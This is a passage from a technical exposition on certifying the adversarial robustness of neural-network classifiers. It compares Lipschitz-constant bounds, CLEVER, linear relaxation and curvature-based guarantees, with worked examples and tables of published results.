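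$$g(u,v) = 3.5 - \max(0,z_1) - \max(0,z_2), \qquad z_1 = 0.5+u+0.5v, \qquad z_2 = 0.5+u-0.5v.$$

The input is the origin, where both units receive 0.5 and the margin is 2.5. Raising $u$ is the quickest way to the boundary, since it raises both units' outputs equally, while the effects of $v$ cancel as long as both units are on. The $l_\infty$ distance to the boundary is 1.25, so no valid guarantee for this input can exceed that.

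### The product of layer norms

Szegedy and colleagues bounded the slope one layer at a time. A layer with weight matrix $W$ can lengthen a change by at most a factor of $\|W\|$, the matrix's operator norm, which in the $l_2$ norm is its largest singular value. ReLU units cannot lengthen a change, because their slope is always 0 or 1. A change that passes through $H$ layers therefore grows by at most

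$$\|W_H\| \times \|W_{H-1}\| \times \cdots \times \|W_1\|.$$

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives this product as an upper bound for networks of linear or convolutional layers whose activation functions have slopes of at most 1.

In the two-unit network, an $l_\infty$ change of size 1 can move $z_1$ and $z_2$ by at most $1+0.5=1.5$ each. If both units' outputs move by at most 1, the margin moves by at most 2. Multiplying 1.5 by 2 gives 3, so the guarantee is $2.5/3 \approx 0.83$.

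The bound is loose because it combines the worst case for each layer, even when no single input change is the worst for all of them. To move $z_1$ by 1.5, an attacker has to raise both $u$ and $v$, which moves $z_2$ by only 0.5. The looseness compounds with depth. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has an $l_2$ operator norm of 2, so the product is 4, although together the two matrices leave every vector unchanged. After ten such pairs the product is about a million, while the true factor is still 1. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) add in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* that the product neglects the activation function, and that the gap can grow exponentially with the number of layers. The product treats every ReLU unit as if it were on, even though a unit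 that is off outputs zero.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, extended the calculation to the components of modern image classifiers. If two parts of a network have Lipschitz constants $L_1$ and $L_2$, running one after the other gives $L_1L_2$, adding their outputs gives $L_1+L_2$, and placing their outputs side by side gives $\sqrt{L_1^2+L_2^2}$. The rule for addition covers the shortcuts in residual networks. If $L$ bounds how fast the vector of logits can change, $\sqrt{2}L$ bounds how fast the margin can change, because the margin is the difference of two logits. The guaranteed $l_2$ distance is therefore the smallest margin divided by $\sqrt{2}L$. A version that handles the last layer separately replaces $\sqrt{2}$ times that layer's norm with the distance between two classes' weight vectors, $\|w_c-w_j\|_2$, which is never larger than the term it replaces.

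This guarantee requires the least computation, since it takes only one calculation per network. Tsuzuku and colleagues find each layer's norm by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the layer and its transpose to a vector until the vector's growth rate settles. The estimates approach the norm from below, so a guarantee needs either a full singular value decomposition or an allowance for the remaining error, which Tsuzuku and colleagues derive.

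To find out why their bound is loose, Tsuzuku and colleagues compared their constant with the steepest gradients they could find. On a conventionally trained network, the constant was about 40 times the steepest gradient found anywhere. That gradient was only 1.13 times the steepest one found near the individual inputs. Their search may have missed steeper gradients, so the factor of 40 could be too high. Still, most of the looseness on this network seems to come from multiplying the norms, and little from using a global constant instead of a local one.

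### Bounding the gradient layer by layer

For a ReLU network, the gradient of the margin at a point $y$ is a product of matrices:

$$\nabla g_j(y)^\top = w^\top\, \Sigma_{H-1}(y)\, W_{H-1} \cdots \Sigma_1(y)\, W_1.$$

Here $w$ is the difference between the last-layer weights of the two classes, and each $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on at $y$ and a 0 for every unit that is off. The weights are fixed, so the gradient depends on $y$ only through which units are on.

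With $k$ units that could be on or off, there may be as many as $2^k$ patterns. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, avoid checking them all with an algorithm called Fast-Lip:

1. Compute a range that contains each unit's input for every point in the ball.
2. Use the ranges to sort the units into those that are always on, always off or uncertain.
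3. For each input coordinate, bound the corresponding entry of the gradient from above and below, working through the layers and choosing the worst state for each uncertain unit.
4. Take the largest absolute value each entry could have, and compute the dual norm of the resulting vector.

The result is at least as large as the steepest slope in the ball, so using it in Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem gives a guarantee. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes Fast-Lip as estimating the same quantity as Certify, an earlier method limited to networks with one hidden layer.

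In the two-unit network, both units are uncertain once the radius exceeds 1/3. The derivative with respect to $u$ can be $-2$, $-1$ or 0, and the derivative with respect to $v$ can be $-0.5$, 0 or 0.5. Fast-Lip adds the largest absolute values, 2 and 0.5, to get a slope of 2.5 and a guarantee of $2.5/2.5=1$. But a derivative of $-2$ requires both units to be on and $\pm 0.5$ requires exactly one, so no point has a slope of 2.5, and the true steepest slope is 2.

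Deeper networks add another source of looseness, because the bounds are passed from one layer to the next as if the bounded quantities could vary independently. Suppose two uncertain units affect the margin with strengths $1+2s$ and $3-2s$, where $s$ is the state (0 or 1) of a unit in a later layer, and the input feeds both units with weight 1. Each strength is at most 3, so interval arithmetic bounds the combined derivative by 6, but the derivative can't exceed 4 because the strengths always add up to 4.

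*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) recovers some of this loss. In the example, both strengths are always positive, so the largest derivative must occur when both units are on. RecurJac fixes them in that state and merges their weights with those of the next layer, which leaves a shallower network to bound. The later unit's contributions then cancel before any bounding, and the result is 4. The algorithm repeats this step wherever it can determine the sign of an entry, and uses plain intervals elsewhere. It also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh.

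The recursion takes at most $H$ times as long as Fast-Lip. On a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network, computing one local constant took 10.5 seconds on a single processor core, compared with 2.4 seconds for the non-recursive method. For small balls, Zhang and colleagues found constants that were sometimes orders of magnitude smaller than Fast-Lip's. As the ball grows, more units become uncertain, until the bound levels off at a value that holds for every input. That value was still orders of magnitude smaller than the product of layer norms.

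Zhang and colleagues also tightened the theorem itself. The original proof multiplies the radius by the steepest slope in the whole ball, although a path from the centre meets the outer parts of the ball only at its end. They replace this product with an integral over balls of increasing radius, so that no change shorter than $R$ alters the decision in favour of class $j$ if

$$\int_0^R L_j(t)\,dt < g_j(x).$$

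For the earlier curved margin $4-(1+t)^2$, this integral is $2R+R^2$. It reaches the margin of 3 at $R=1$, which is the true distance, whereas the original theorem gave 0.823. In the two-unit network, the slope bound is 2 up to a radius of 1/3 and 2.5 beyond it, so using the integral raises Fast-Lip's guarantee from 1 to 1.07. In practice, the method computes the slope bound at 30 radii and adds up the pieces in a way that never underestimates the integral.

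### Exact local constants

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, compute the exact steepest slope for the $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ norms. Their method, LipMIP, writes the problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit's state is represented by a variable that is either 0 or 1. Linear constraints link the states to the input and the gradient to the states, so a standard solver can search all the patterns that occur in the region. Unlike Fast-Lip, LipMIP cannot combine entries from incompatible patterns. In the two-unit network, it would find the slope of 2, and the guarantee would equal the true distance of 1.25.

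ReLU networks have corners where the gradient is undefined, and backpropagation can return a wrong value there. Jordan and Dimakis give the example

$$I(x) = 2x - \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x),$$

which is just $x$ written in a roundabout way. Its slope is 1 everywhere, but the software library PyTorch returns 2 at $x=0$, because it sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0. They prove that this problem arises only in exceptional networks, which make up a set of measure zero among all possible weights.

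Computing the exact constant can take exponential time. Jordan and Dimakis show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate it even to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound on the slope, as does LipLP, which lets the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values.

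They used the exact constants to measure the errors of other methods on two kinds of small network. The first has three hidden layers of 20 units, separates handwritten 1s from 7s, and was tested on $l_\infty$ balls of radius 0.1. The second has ten inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units, and was trained on artificial data and tested over a whole unit cube. A positive error in the table means the computed slope is too large.

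| Method | Type of answer | Error, digits | Error, artificial data | Time, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of randomly sampled gradients | Lower bound on slope | $-42\%$ | $-33\%$ | 0.3 s |
| CLEVER | Estimate | $-37\%$ | $+28\%$ | 21 s |
| LipMIP | Exact | 0 | 0 | 69 s |
| LipLP | Upper bound on slope | $+39\%$ | $+362\%$ | 0.2 s |
| Fast-Lip | Upper bound on slope | $+63\%$ | $+388\%$ | 0.002 s |
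| Product of layer norms | Upper bound on slope | $+213\%$ | $+997\%$ | under 0.001 s |

Overestimating the slope by $63\%$ reduces the margin divided by the slope to 61% of what the exact constant would give. The figures for the norm product include an extra loss, because Jordan and Dimakis computed the product in the $l_2$ norm and multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$ to convert it. The fast upper bounds had far larger errors over the whole cube, where many more units are probably uncertain. The errors also grew during training, so a method's accuracy on an untrained network is weak evidence of its accuracy on the trained one.

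Even an exact Lipschitz constant may not give the exact distance, as with the earlier margin $e^{-t}-e^{-3}$. For a single input, the time is better spent on a complete verifier, which needs similar constraints for the network's output but none for its gradient. Jordan and Dimakis see the advantage of a Lipschitz constant as supporting claims about many inputs in a region.

Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, compute an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. They then run a test that can show the bound to be exact. The programs are intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLU units, so they first construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the input.

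### CLEVER

Weng and colleagues designed CLEVER for networks too large for any of the tighter bounds. It samples gradients in the ball and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate how steep the slope could get. In their main experiments, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points and kept the largest gradient norm from each batch. To these 500 maxima they fitted a reverse Weibull distribution,

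$$G(y) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right\} \quad \text{for } y < a, \qquad G(y) = 1 \quad \text{for } y \ge a.$$

The largest possible value of this distribution, $a$, is the estimate of the steepest slope. The score is the margin divided by $a$, capped at the radius of the ball. The score requires 512,000 gradients for each rival class, but backpropagation can compute them for a network of any size, including ImageNet classifiers.

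In a statistical test, the reverse Weibull distribution was compatible with the maxima for nearly all images. However, the test only checks the fit to the sampled gradients. If the margin drops steeply in a region so small that no sample lands in it, the fitted distribution doesn't reflect the drop.

Such regions are easy to miss in high dimensions. If points are sampled uniformly from a ball in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, only about one in 2,600 lies within 99% of the radius from the center. With the $l_2$ radius of 5 that Weng and colleagues used, practically no sample lies within 4 of the image, yet attacks on their MNIST networks succeeded with average changes between 1.1 and 2.7. The score therefore depends on gradients sampled farther from the image than these attacks typically reach.

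The CLEVER score is an estimate and can be too high or too low, as the table above shows. On the digit networks, CLEVER's slope was 37% too small, so the margin divided by the slope is 1.6 times what the exact constant gives. Fitting a distribution corrected little of the underestimate from plain random sampling. On the artificial data, CLEVER's slope was too large.

Attacks can reveal some of the scores that exceed the true distance. In Weng and colleagues' tests on the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, the $l_2$ score exceeded the size of a change found by the Carlini–Wagner attack for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. For two other ImageNet networks, the share was at most 4%. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score against the runner-up class was 0.599, more than twice the attack's average of 0.262.

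Goodfellow's counterexample, a rounding step that makes the network flat almost everywhere, shows that CLEVER's error can be arbitrarily large. He also points out that gradients can mislead without any deliberate construction, because computers store numbers with finite precision. Every function a computer evaluates is therefore either constant or changes in jumps, which sampled gradients miss. A sigmoid unit, for example, can level off so far that its gradient rounds to zero. CLEVER does not detect this, so a user cannot tell whether a high score reflects a robust network or a failed measurement.

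In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply that the score is a tool for a network's designers, who know about any rounding step. The designers can replace that step's gradient with the gradient of the identity function, a technique known as backward pass differentiable approximation. The paper adds that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids the flattening caused by softmax, and computes gradients by backpropagation rather than from small differences in the output.

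To test the replacement, they scored a 121-layer ImageNet network with and without a step that reduces each colour channel from 8 bits to 3. Adding the step lowered the average score for random target classes from 0.356 to 0.262, so the rounding no longer made the network appear more robust. The reply therefore answers the counterexample for rounding steps the user knows about, but Goodfellow had already acknowledged that a user who knows the cause could remove it. His objection about silent failures still applies when the cause is unknown, and the maximum is still sampled rather than proved after the gradient is replaced. The reply also introduces a score based on second derivatives, which it estimates by sampling too.

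### Linear relaxation

The first-order estimate uses the margin's Taylor linearisation at the input, which can lie above or below the margin elsewhere. Linear relaxation instead encloses each activation function between two straight lines that are valid over the whole range of inputs the unit can receive. This gives a lower bound on the margin that holds throughout the ball, though the bound may not equal the margin anywhere.

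Weng and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, Fast-Lin, alongside Fast-Lip. If a ReLU unit's input $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $r>0$, then

$$\frac{r}{r-l}\,z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{r}{r-l}\,(z-l).$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin. Units that are always on or always off are already linear, so they need no relaxation.

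In the two-unit network, an $l_\infty$ change of size 1 moves each unit's input by at most 1.5 from its starting value of 0.5. Both inputs therefore lie in $[-1,2]$, and the lines are

$$\frac{2z}{3} \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{2(z+1)}{3}.$$

The margin subtracts both outputs, so a lower bound on the margin needs the upper lines:

$$g(u,v) \ge 3.5 - \frac{2(z_1+1)}{3} - \frac{2(z_2+1)}{3} = 3.5 - \frac{2(3+2u)}{3} = 1.5 - \frac{4u}{3}.$$

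In the ball, $u$ is at most 1, so the margin is at least $1.5-1.33=0.17$. Because the margin stays positive, no change of size 1 or less alters the decision.

Interval bound propagation needs less computation because it passes only each unit's range from layer to layer. Each unit's output can be as large as 2, so the method's lower bound on the margin is $3.5-2-2=-0.5$, which proves nothing at this radius. Linear relaxation gives a tighter bound because it tracks how the units depend on the input, so the effects of $v$ cancel.

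The tangent at the origin is $2.5-2u$. It is not a lower bound over the ball, because it equals 4.5 at $u=-1$ and the margin never exceeds 3.5. The relaxed line $1.5-4u/3$ stays below the margin everywhere in the ball, and at the origin it is lower by 1. The first-order estimate is $2.5/2=1.25$. It is exact here because both units stay on along the shortest path to the boundary, but the estimate alone does not prove that it is exact.

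A larger ball widens the ranges, so the method has to recompute the lines to find the largest radius it can guarantee. For a radius $\epsilon$ above 1/3, the same steps give a lower bound of $8/3 - 5\epsilon/2$ on the margin. The bound reaches zero at $\epsilon = 16/15 \approx 1.07$, while the true distance is 1.25. For larger networks, a binary search finds the largest radius.

For networks with more layers, Fast-Lin replaces the units with lines one layer at a time, working back from the margin to the input. At each unit it chooses the upper or lower line according to the sign of the unit's combined weight. The result is a linear function of the input, and Hölder's inequality gives its minimum over the ball. The same procedure, applied to the part of the network before each hidden unit, gives that unit's range. Each layer takes about as much computation as the matrix products in an ordinary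 prediction.

Weng and colleagues reported in 2018 that Fast-Lin could handle networks with up to seven layers or more than 10,000 units within tens of seconds per image on one processor core. Its guarantees were within 35% of those from linear programming, which uses a more flexible relaxation. Fast-Lin was also 33 to 14,000 times as fast. A group working on robust training independently derived the same layer-by-layer procedure from the theory of linear programming. CROWN, a related method, extends the idea to other activation functions and can choose the lower line separately for each unit.

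### Tightness, depth and training

The next table shows how the guarantees change with depth. Weng and colleagues averaged the $l_\infty$ results over 100 images with random target classes. The networks have 1,024 or 2,048 units in each hidden layer. Layer counts include the output layer.

| Network | Product of layer norms | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Change found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.0026 | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 0.129 |
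| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.00007 | 0.0124 | 0.0222 | 0.148 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.00001 | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | below 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 0.0017 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | below 0.00001 | 0.00007 | 0.0009 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | below 0.00001 | 0.00008 | 0.0013 | 0.022 |

As the MNIST networks go from two to four layers, the attack's changes stay about the same size, but Fast-Lin's guarantee falls by a factor of nearly four and Fast-Lip's by a factor of nearly ten. The guarantees probably became looser, though the true distances may have fallen and the attack failed to find the smaller changes. The CIFAR-10 guarantees are valid but have little practical value, because they are all smaller than the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, which is about 0.004 if pixels range from 0 to 1.

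The ranking also depends on the norm. In the $l_2$ norm, the product of layer norms guaranteed 0.177 on the four-layer MNIST network, almost as much as Fast-Lin's 0.189 and far more than Fast-Lip's 0.065. On the two-layer network in the $l_1$ norm, Fast-Lip gave the largest guarantee, 5.10, compared with Fast-Lin's 3.88. Since all these numbers are valid guarantees, a user can compute several and keep the largest.

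Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the true $l_1$ distance for a network with $n$ units. For 10,000 units, $\ln n$ is about 9. This is a worst-case result, and the distance may be much easier to approximate for a particular trained network.

For a single ReLU unit, the loss has a simple formula. The upper line is farthest from the ReLU at $z=0$, where the gap is

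$$\frac{r\,|l|}{r-l}.$$

The gap is 0.67 for the range $[-1,2]$, about 0.1 for $[-0.1,2]$, and zero for a unit that is always on or off. A relaxation is therefore tight when few units are uncertain, when their ranges extend only slightly past zero on one side, or when their outputs have small weights. All three conditions depend on training. Depth makes the relaxation looser because loose ranges in one layer widen the ranges in the next, which makes more units uncertain.

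The choice of the lower line also matters. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. Over $[-1,2]$, the area between the ReLU and the lower line is 1 for $2z/3$ and $1/2$ for $z$. Fast-Lin uses parallel lines because they are quick to compute, although other lines can be tighter.

*On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) analyses how the gap between relaxed and exact bounds depends on the network's weights, width and depth, and on the choice of lines. Tang finds that tightness can depend heavily on the configuration of the trained network. A tightness ratio measured on one network is therefore a poor guide to another, even with the same method.

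Better lines for individual units have limited benefit. Tang cites experiments in which even the best convex relaxation that treats each ReLU separately closed little of the gap to the exact answer. Later methods therefore relax several units together, which preserves some of the connections between them. A semidefinite relaxation can be tight for a network with a single layer but is probably not tight for deeper ones.

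Adversarial training greatly increases the guarantees. On a four-layer MNIST network with random target classes, Fast-Lin's average guarantee rose from 0.008 to 0.112 after adversarial training with an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.3. On a three-layer network, it rose from 0.022 to 0.173. Training may have moved the boundary farther away, made the relaxation tighter, or both. Separating these effects also requires the boundary distances of the same networks.

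## When the linear estimate is accurate

The first-order estimate is exact when the margin function is linear. Otherwise, its error depends on how much the gradient changes between the input and the boundary. A proven bound on this change gives a guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary and a maximum error for the estimate.

### The guarantee from a curvature bound

Take one rival class and write $g$ for the margin at the input and $a = \|\nabla g(x)\|_q$ for the size of its gradient there. A curvature bound is a number $K$ such that, for every other input $y$,

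$$\|\nabla g(y) - \nabla g(x)\|_q \le K\,\|y-x\|_p.$$

At distance $t$ from the input, the slope is then at most $a + Kt$. A change of length $r$ can therefore lower the margin by at most

$$\int_0^r (a + Kt)\,dt = ar + \tfrac{1}{2}Kr^2.$$

The margin cannot reach zero before this quantity equals $g$, so the guaranteed distance is the positive solution of $g - ar - Kr^2/2 = 0$:

$$r_- = \frac{-a+\sqrt{a^2+2Kg}}{K} = \frac{2g}{a+\sqrt{a^2+2Kg}}.$$

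*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) proves this formula for all $l_p$ norms and takes the smallest value over all rivals. The formula has the same form as the parabola correction to the first-order estimate, but that correction used the acceleration measured at the input, which does not bound the acceleration at other points.

For the curved margin $4-(1+t)^2$ at $t=0$, we have $g=3$, $a=2$ and $K=2$, so

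$$r_- = \frac{-2+\sqrt{4+12}}{2} = 1,$$

which is the true distance. The bound is exact here because the slope steepens at the maximum rate $K$ all the way to the boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem gave 0.823.

The formula also works for the margin $1-0.1u-v^2$, where the first-order estimate was 10. With $a=0.1$ and $K=2$, the guaranteed $l_2$ distance is 0.95, and the true distance is just under 1.

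The boundary can be closer than the linear estimate only if the margin function bends downward, so in the $l_2$ norm $K$ needs to bound only the negative curvature. A convex margin function has no negative curvature, so $K=0$ and the guarantee equals the first-order estimate, as in the earlier tangent argument. If $K$ holds only within a ball of radius $R$ around the input, the guarantee is the smaller of $r_-$ and $R$.

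### How small the curvature must be

Entesari and colleagues also derive an upper bound. A step of length $r$ straight against the gradient lowers the margin by at least $ar - Kr^2/2$. If $2Kg \le a^2$, this reaches $g$ at

$$r_+ = \frac{2g}{a+\sqrt{a^2-2Kg}},$$

so the margin must reach zero somewhere on a step of this length. Now let $s = Kg/a^2$, and recall that the first-order estimate is $\hat d = g/a$. The distance $d$ to a tie with this rival then satisfies

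$$\frac{2}{1+\sqrt{1+2s}} \;\le\; \frac{d}{\hat d} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1+\sqrt{1-2s}},$$

where the right-hand inequality needs $s \le 1/2$. For small $s$ the two limits are close to $1-s/2$ and $1+s/2$. The estimate is therefore accurate when $Kg$ is small beside the squared gradient norm.

| $s = Kg/a^2$ | True distance is at least | True distance is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 of the estimate | 1.005 times the estimate |
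| 0.1 | 0.954 | 1.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.828 | 2 |
| 1.5 (the margin $4-(1+t)^2$) | 0.667 | no limit |
| 200 (the margin $1-0.1u-v^2$) | 0.095 | no limit |

Multiplying all logits by ten leaves $s$ unchanged. Moving the input towards the boundary makes $g$ smaller, so the estimate becomes more accurate unless the gradient also shrinks. A large $s$ doesn't prove the estimate is wrong, because the true curvature may be far below $K$ or may bend the margin upwards.

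A curvature bound does not always beat a slope bound. If $L$ is the steepest slope anywhere, the guarantee $g/L$ is the smaller of the two exactly when

$$K < \frac{2L(L-a)}{g}.$$

This follows from a condition in Entesari and colleagues' paper. With $L=3$, $a=1$ and $g=2$, the threshold is $K=6$, at which both methods guarantee the same distance, 2/3. Curvature bounds therefore help most when the slope at the input is well below the steepest slope and the margin is small.

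### Curvature bounds for real networks

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, bound the curvature of fully connected networks with smooth activation functions, in the $l_2$ norm. They start from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a network with one hidden layer, in the notation used for Hein and Andriushchenko's formula, the Hessian of the margin at $y$ is

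$$\nabla^2 g(y) = \sum_r v_r\,\sigma''(\langle u_r,y\rangle)\,u_r u_r^\top.$$

The input affects only the factors $\sigma''$, which lie in a known range (0 to 1/4 for softplus with $a=1$). Choosing the largest or smallest possible term for every unit gives two fixed matrices, and their extreme eigenvalues bound the curvature at every input.

With more layers, the Hessian has one such term for each hidden layer. Singla and Feizi bound each layer's term by the product of three quantities: the largest value of $|\sigma''|$, an upper bound on how much any unit in that layer can affect the output, and the square of an upper bound on how much the layers up to that point can stretch a change in the input. The bound on stretching is again a product of layer norms, which is loose.

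The square comes from the chain rule. For a function $f$ applied after a function $h$, write $L_f$ and $L_h$ for their slope bounds and $K_f$ and $K_h$ for their curvature bounds. Entesari and colleagues' composition rule then has the form

$$K_{f\circ h} \le L_f K_h + K_f L_h^2.$$

Moving the input to $h$ changes the slope of $h$, and $f$ multiplies the effect of this change by up to $L_f$. It also moves the input to $f$ by up to $L_h$ per unit, which changes the slope of $f$. The slope of $h$ then multiplies that change by up to a second factor of $L_h$.

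If the product of norms is 40 times too large, its square is 1,600 times too large. For large $K$, the guarantee $r_-$ is close to $\sqrt{2g/K}$, so a curvature bound that is 1,600 times too large makes the guarantee only about 40 times smaller.

Singla and Feizi don't use the closed formula. For a chosen weight $\eta$, they look for the input $x'$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x'-x\|_2^2 + \eta\,g(x').$$

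If $|\eta|K \le 1$, the curvature of the distance term outweighs that of the network, so the whole expression is convex and gradient steps lead to its global minimum. If the margin is zero at that minimum, the point is provably the nearest tie with this rival, because the second term vanishes wherever the margin is zero, so no other such point can be closer to $x$. Otherwise, the best weight still gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest tie.

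The algorithm tries up to 30 values of $\eta$ with up to 20 gradient steps each, so it computes up to 600 gradients for each rival class. Singla and Feizi normally checked only the class with the second-highest score at the input, but another class may have a nearer boundary. A full guarantee with ten classes would require checking all nine rivals, which would take up to 5,400 gradients per image.

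The larger drawback is that the network has to be trained for low curvature. The table gives average guaranteed $l_2$ distances on MNIST for networks with sigmoid units. CROWN is the linear relaxation method for general activation functions.

| Layers | Curvature penalty in training | Test accuracy | CROWN | Curvature guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 98.37% | 0.284 | 0.485 |
| 2 | Yes | 98.08% | 0.325 | 0.847 |
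| 3 | No | 98.37% | 0.246 | 0.069 |
| 3 | Yes | 97.71% | 0.398 | 1.078 |
| 4 | No | 98.39% | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 4 | Yes | 97.41% | 0.406 | 1.053 |

Without the penalty, the curvature guarantee shrinks by a factor of about 100 between two and four layers, while CROWN's falls by less than a third. With the penalty, the curvature guarantee is more than 2.5 times CROWN's at every depth, for a loss of at most one percentage point of accuracy. (The paper prints the same two guarantees for another three-layer network, so one of these entries may be a copying error.)

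With a stronger penalty, the search also provably found the nearest point for 44.17% of images on the two-layer network, 22.59% on the three-layer network and 19.53% on the four-layer network. Without the penalty, it did so for 2.24%, 0.12% and 0.01%. Test accuracy fell by half a percentage point for the two-layer network and by three points for the four-layer one.

Bounding the curvature only near the input raised the average guarantee of an ordinary two-layer network from 0.50 to 0.58. For deeper networks, Singla and Feizi found no significant improvement over the global bound. They left CIFAR-10 out of their main comparisons because shallow fully connected networks do poorly on it.

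### Linear regions of ReLU networks

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so no finite $K$ holds across the jump. Between jumps the network is exactly linear. All inputs with the same pattern of active units form a linear region, a polyhedron whose faces are where some unit switches.

The first-order step leads from $x$ to the linearised boundary point. If that point lies in the same region as $x$, the linear formula is correct there and the margin really is zero. The estimate then equals the distance to an actual boundary point. A single prediction is enough to check this, by comparing the two patterns of active units. But the check proves only an upper bound, because a closer boundary point may lie in another region. Consider

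$$g(u,v) = 1 - 0.1u - 2\max(0,\,v-0.1).$$

The estimate at the origin is 10, and the point $(10,0)$ is on the boundary and in the same region as the origin. But the unit switches on at $v=0.1$, and the margin then falls so steeply that the boundary is only about 0.6 away.

Proving that the estimate is the true distance requires a whole ball inside the region. Let $z_k(x)$ be the value that unit $k$ receives before its ReLU. Inside the region, every $z_k$ is a linear function of the input, so the exact distance formula gives the distance to each face. The largest ball that fits around $x$ has radius

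$$\rho_{\text{lin}} = \min_k \frac{|z_k(x)|}{\|\nabla z_k(x)\|_q}.$$

The margin is linear throughout this ball. If $\hat d$, the smallest estimate over all rivals, is at most $\rho_{\text{lin}}$, then $\hat d$ equals the distance to the decision boundary. If $\hat d$ is larger, no change shorter than $\rho_{\text{lin}}$ alters the decision, but the linear region doesn't determine the effect of longer changes.

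Two groups used this to train networks with larger linear regions. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, wanted gradients that remain stable around an input. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU Networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, trained for robustness by pushing both the region's faces and the linearised decision boundary away from the training images.

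The guarantee from a region can be much smaller than the true distance, as in the two-unit network from the discussion of deep networks. In the $l_\infty$ norm, $\rho_{\text{lin}} = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3$, while Fast-Lip guaranteed 1 and the true distance is 1.25.

The linear regions of a larger network have more faces, and the distance to the closest face sets the radius. A single unit close to its switching point makes the radius tiny, even if that unit hardly affects the margin. The estimate may then remain accurate across many regions, but this is not proved. Linear relaxation and gradient bounds can give guarantees beyond the radius because they limit the effect of a switch.

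### An error theorem for searches along the gradient

The 2022 paper by Brau and colleagues, *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, gives a different kind of error bound. Instead of dividing the margin by the gradient norm, it follows the straight line against the gradient until the margin first reaches zero. Write $t(x)$ for the $l_2$ length of this path. It cannot be shorter than the boundary distance, because it ends on the boundary. The theorem limits how much longer it can be. For every constant $\rho$ between $\sqrt 2$ and 2, there is a radius $\sigma(\rho)$ such that

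$$d(x) \le t(x) \le \rho\,d(x) \qquad \text{whenever } d(x) < \sigma(\rho).$$

The proof needs two facts about the nearest boundary point $p$. Close enough to the boundary, the gradient at $x$ makes an angle of less than $\alpha$ with the gradient at $p$. And the part of the boundary within distance $d$ of $p$ lies in a flat slab that extends $\beta d$ to either side of $p$. The far side of the slab is at distance $(1+\beta)d$ from $x$, and a line tilted by $\alpha$ reaches it after at most

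$$\frac{(1+\beta)\,d}{\cos\alpha}.$$

By then the line has crossed the boundary. The argument requires $\beta \le \cos 2\alpha$, so that the line meets the slab close enough to $p$. With $\beta = \cos 2\alpha$, the factor simplifies to $\rho = 2\cos\alpha$. The stated theorem therefore never gives a constant below $\sqrt2$, even for inputs almost on the boundary. Choosing a smaller $\beta$ in the same proof can give a constant below $\sqrt2$, but in a narrower neighbourhood. For example, $\alpha=10°$ and $\beta=0.05$ give 1.07.

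The paper also proves a lower limit on the radius:

$$\sigma(\rho) \ge \min\left\{\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\cos\alpha),\; 2\cos 2\alpha\right\} \times \frac{\text{smallest gradient norm}}{\text{largest Hessian norm}},$$

where both norms refer to a neighbourhood of the boundary. The first factor is largest at $\rho^* \approx 1.461$, where it is about 0.135. So if the gradient norm is never below 1 and the Hessian norm never above 1, the theorem covers inputs up to 0.135 from the boundary.

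This constant is conservative. If the same limit on the Hessian holds everywhere, $s$ is at most about 0.144 for these inputs. Dividing the upper limit $r_+$ by the lower limit $r_-$ then shows that $t(x)$ is at most 1.16 times the true distance, rather than 1.46.

The theorem makes three assumptions about each margin function:

- It has derivatives of every order.
- It is positive outside some large ball, which keeps the boundary bounded.
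- Its gradient is not zero anywhere on the boundary.

Brau and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions don't hold for networks in general. They can make the second hold by changing the function far from the data. For the other two, they assume, without checking, that the network is a quantised version of a function that satisfies them.

If $\sigma$ is known, the theorem gives a guarantee for every input. Either $d(x)$ is at least $\sigma$ or the error bound applies, so

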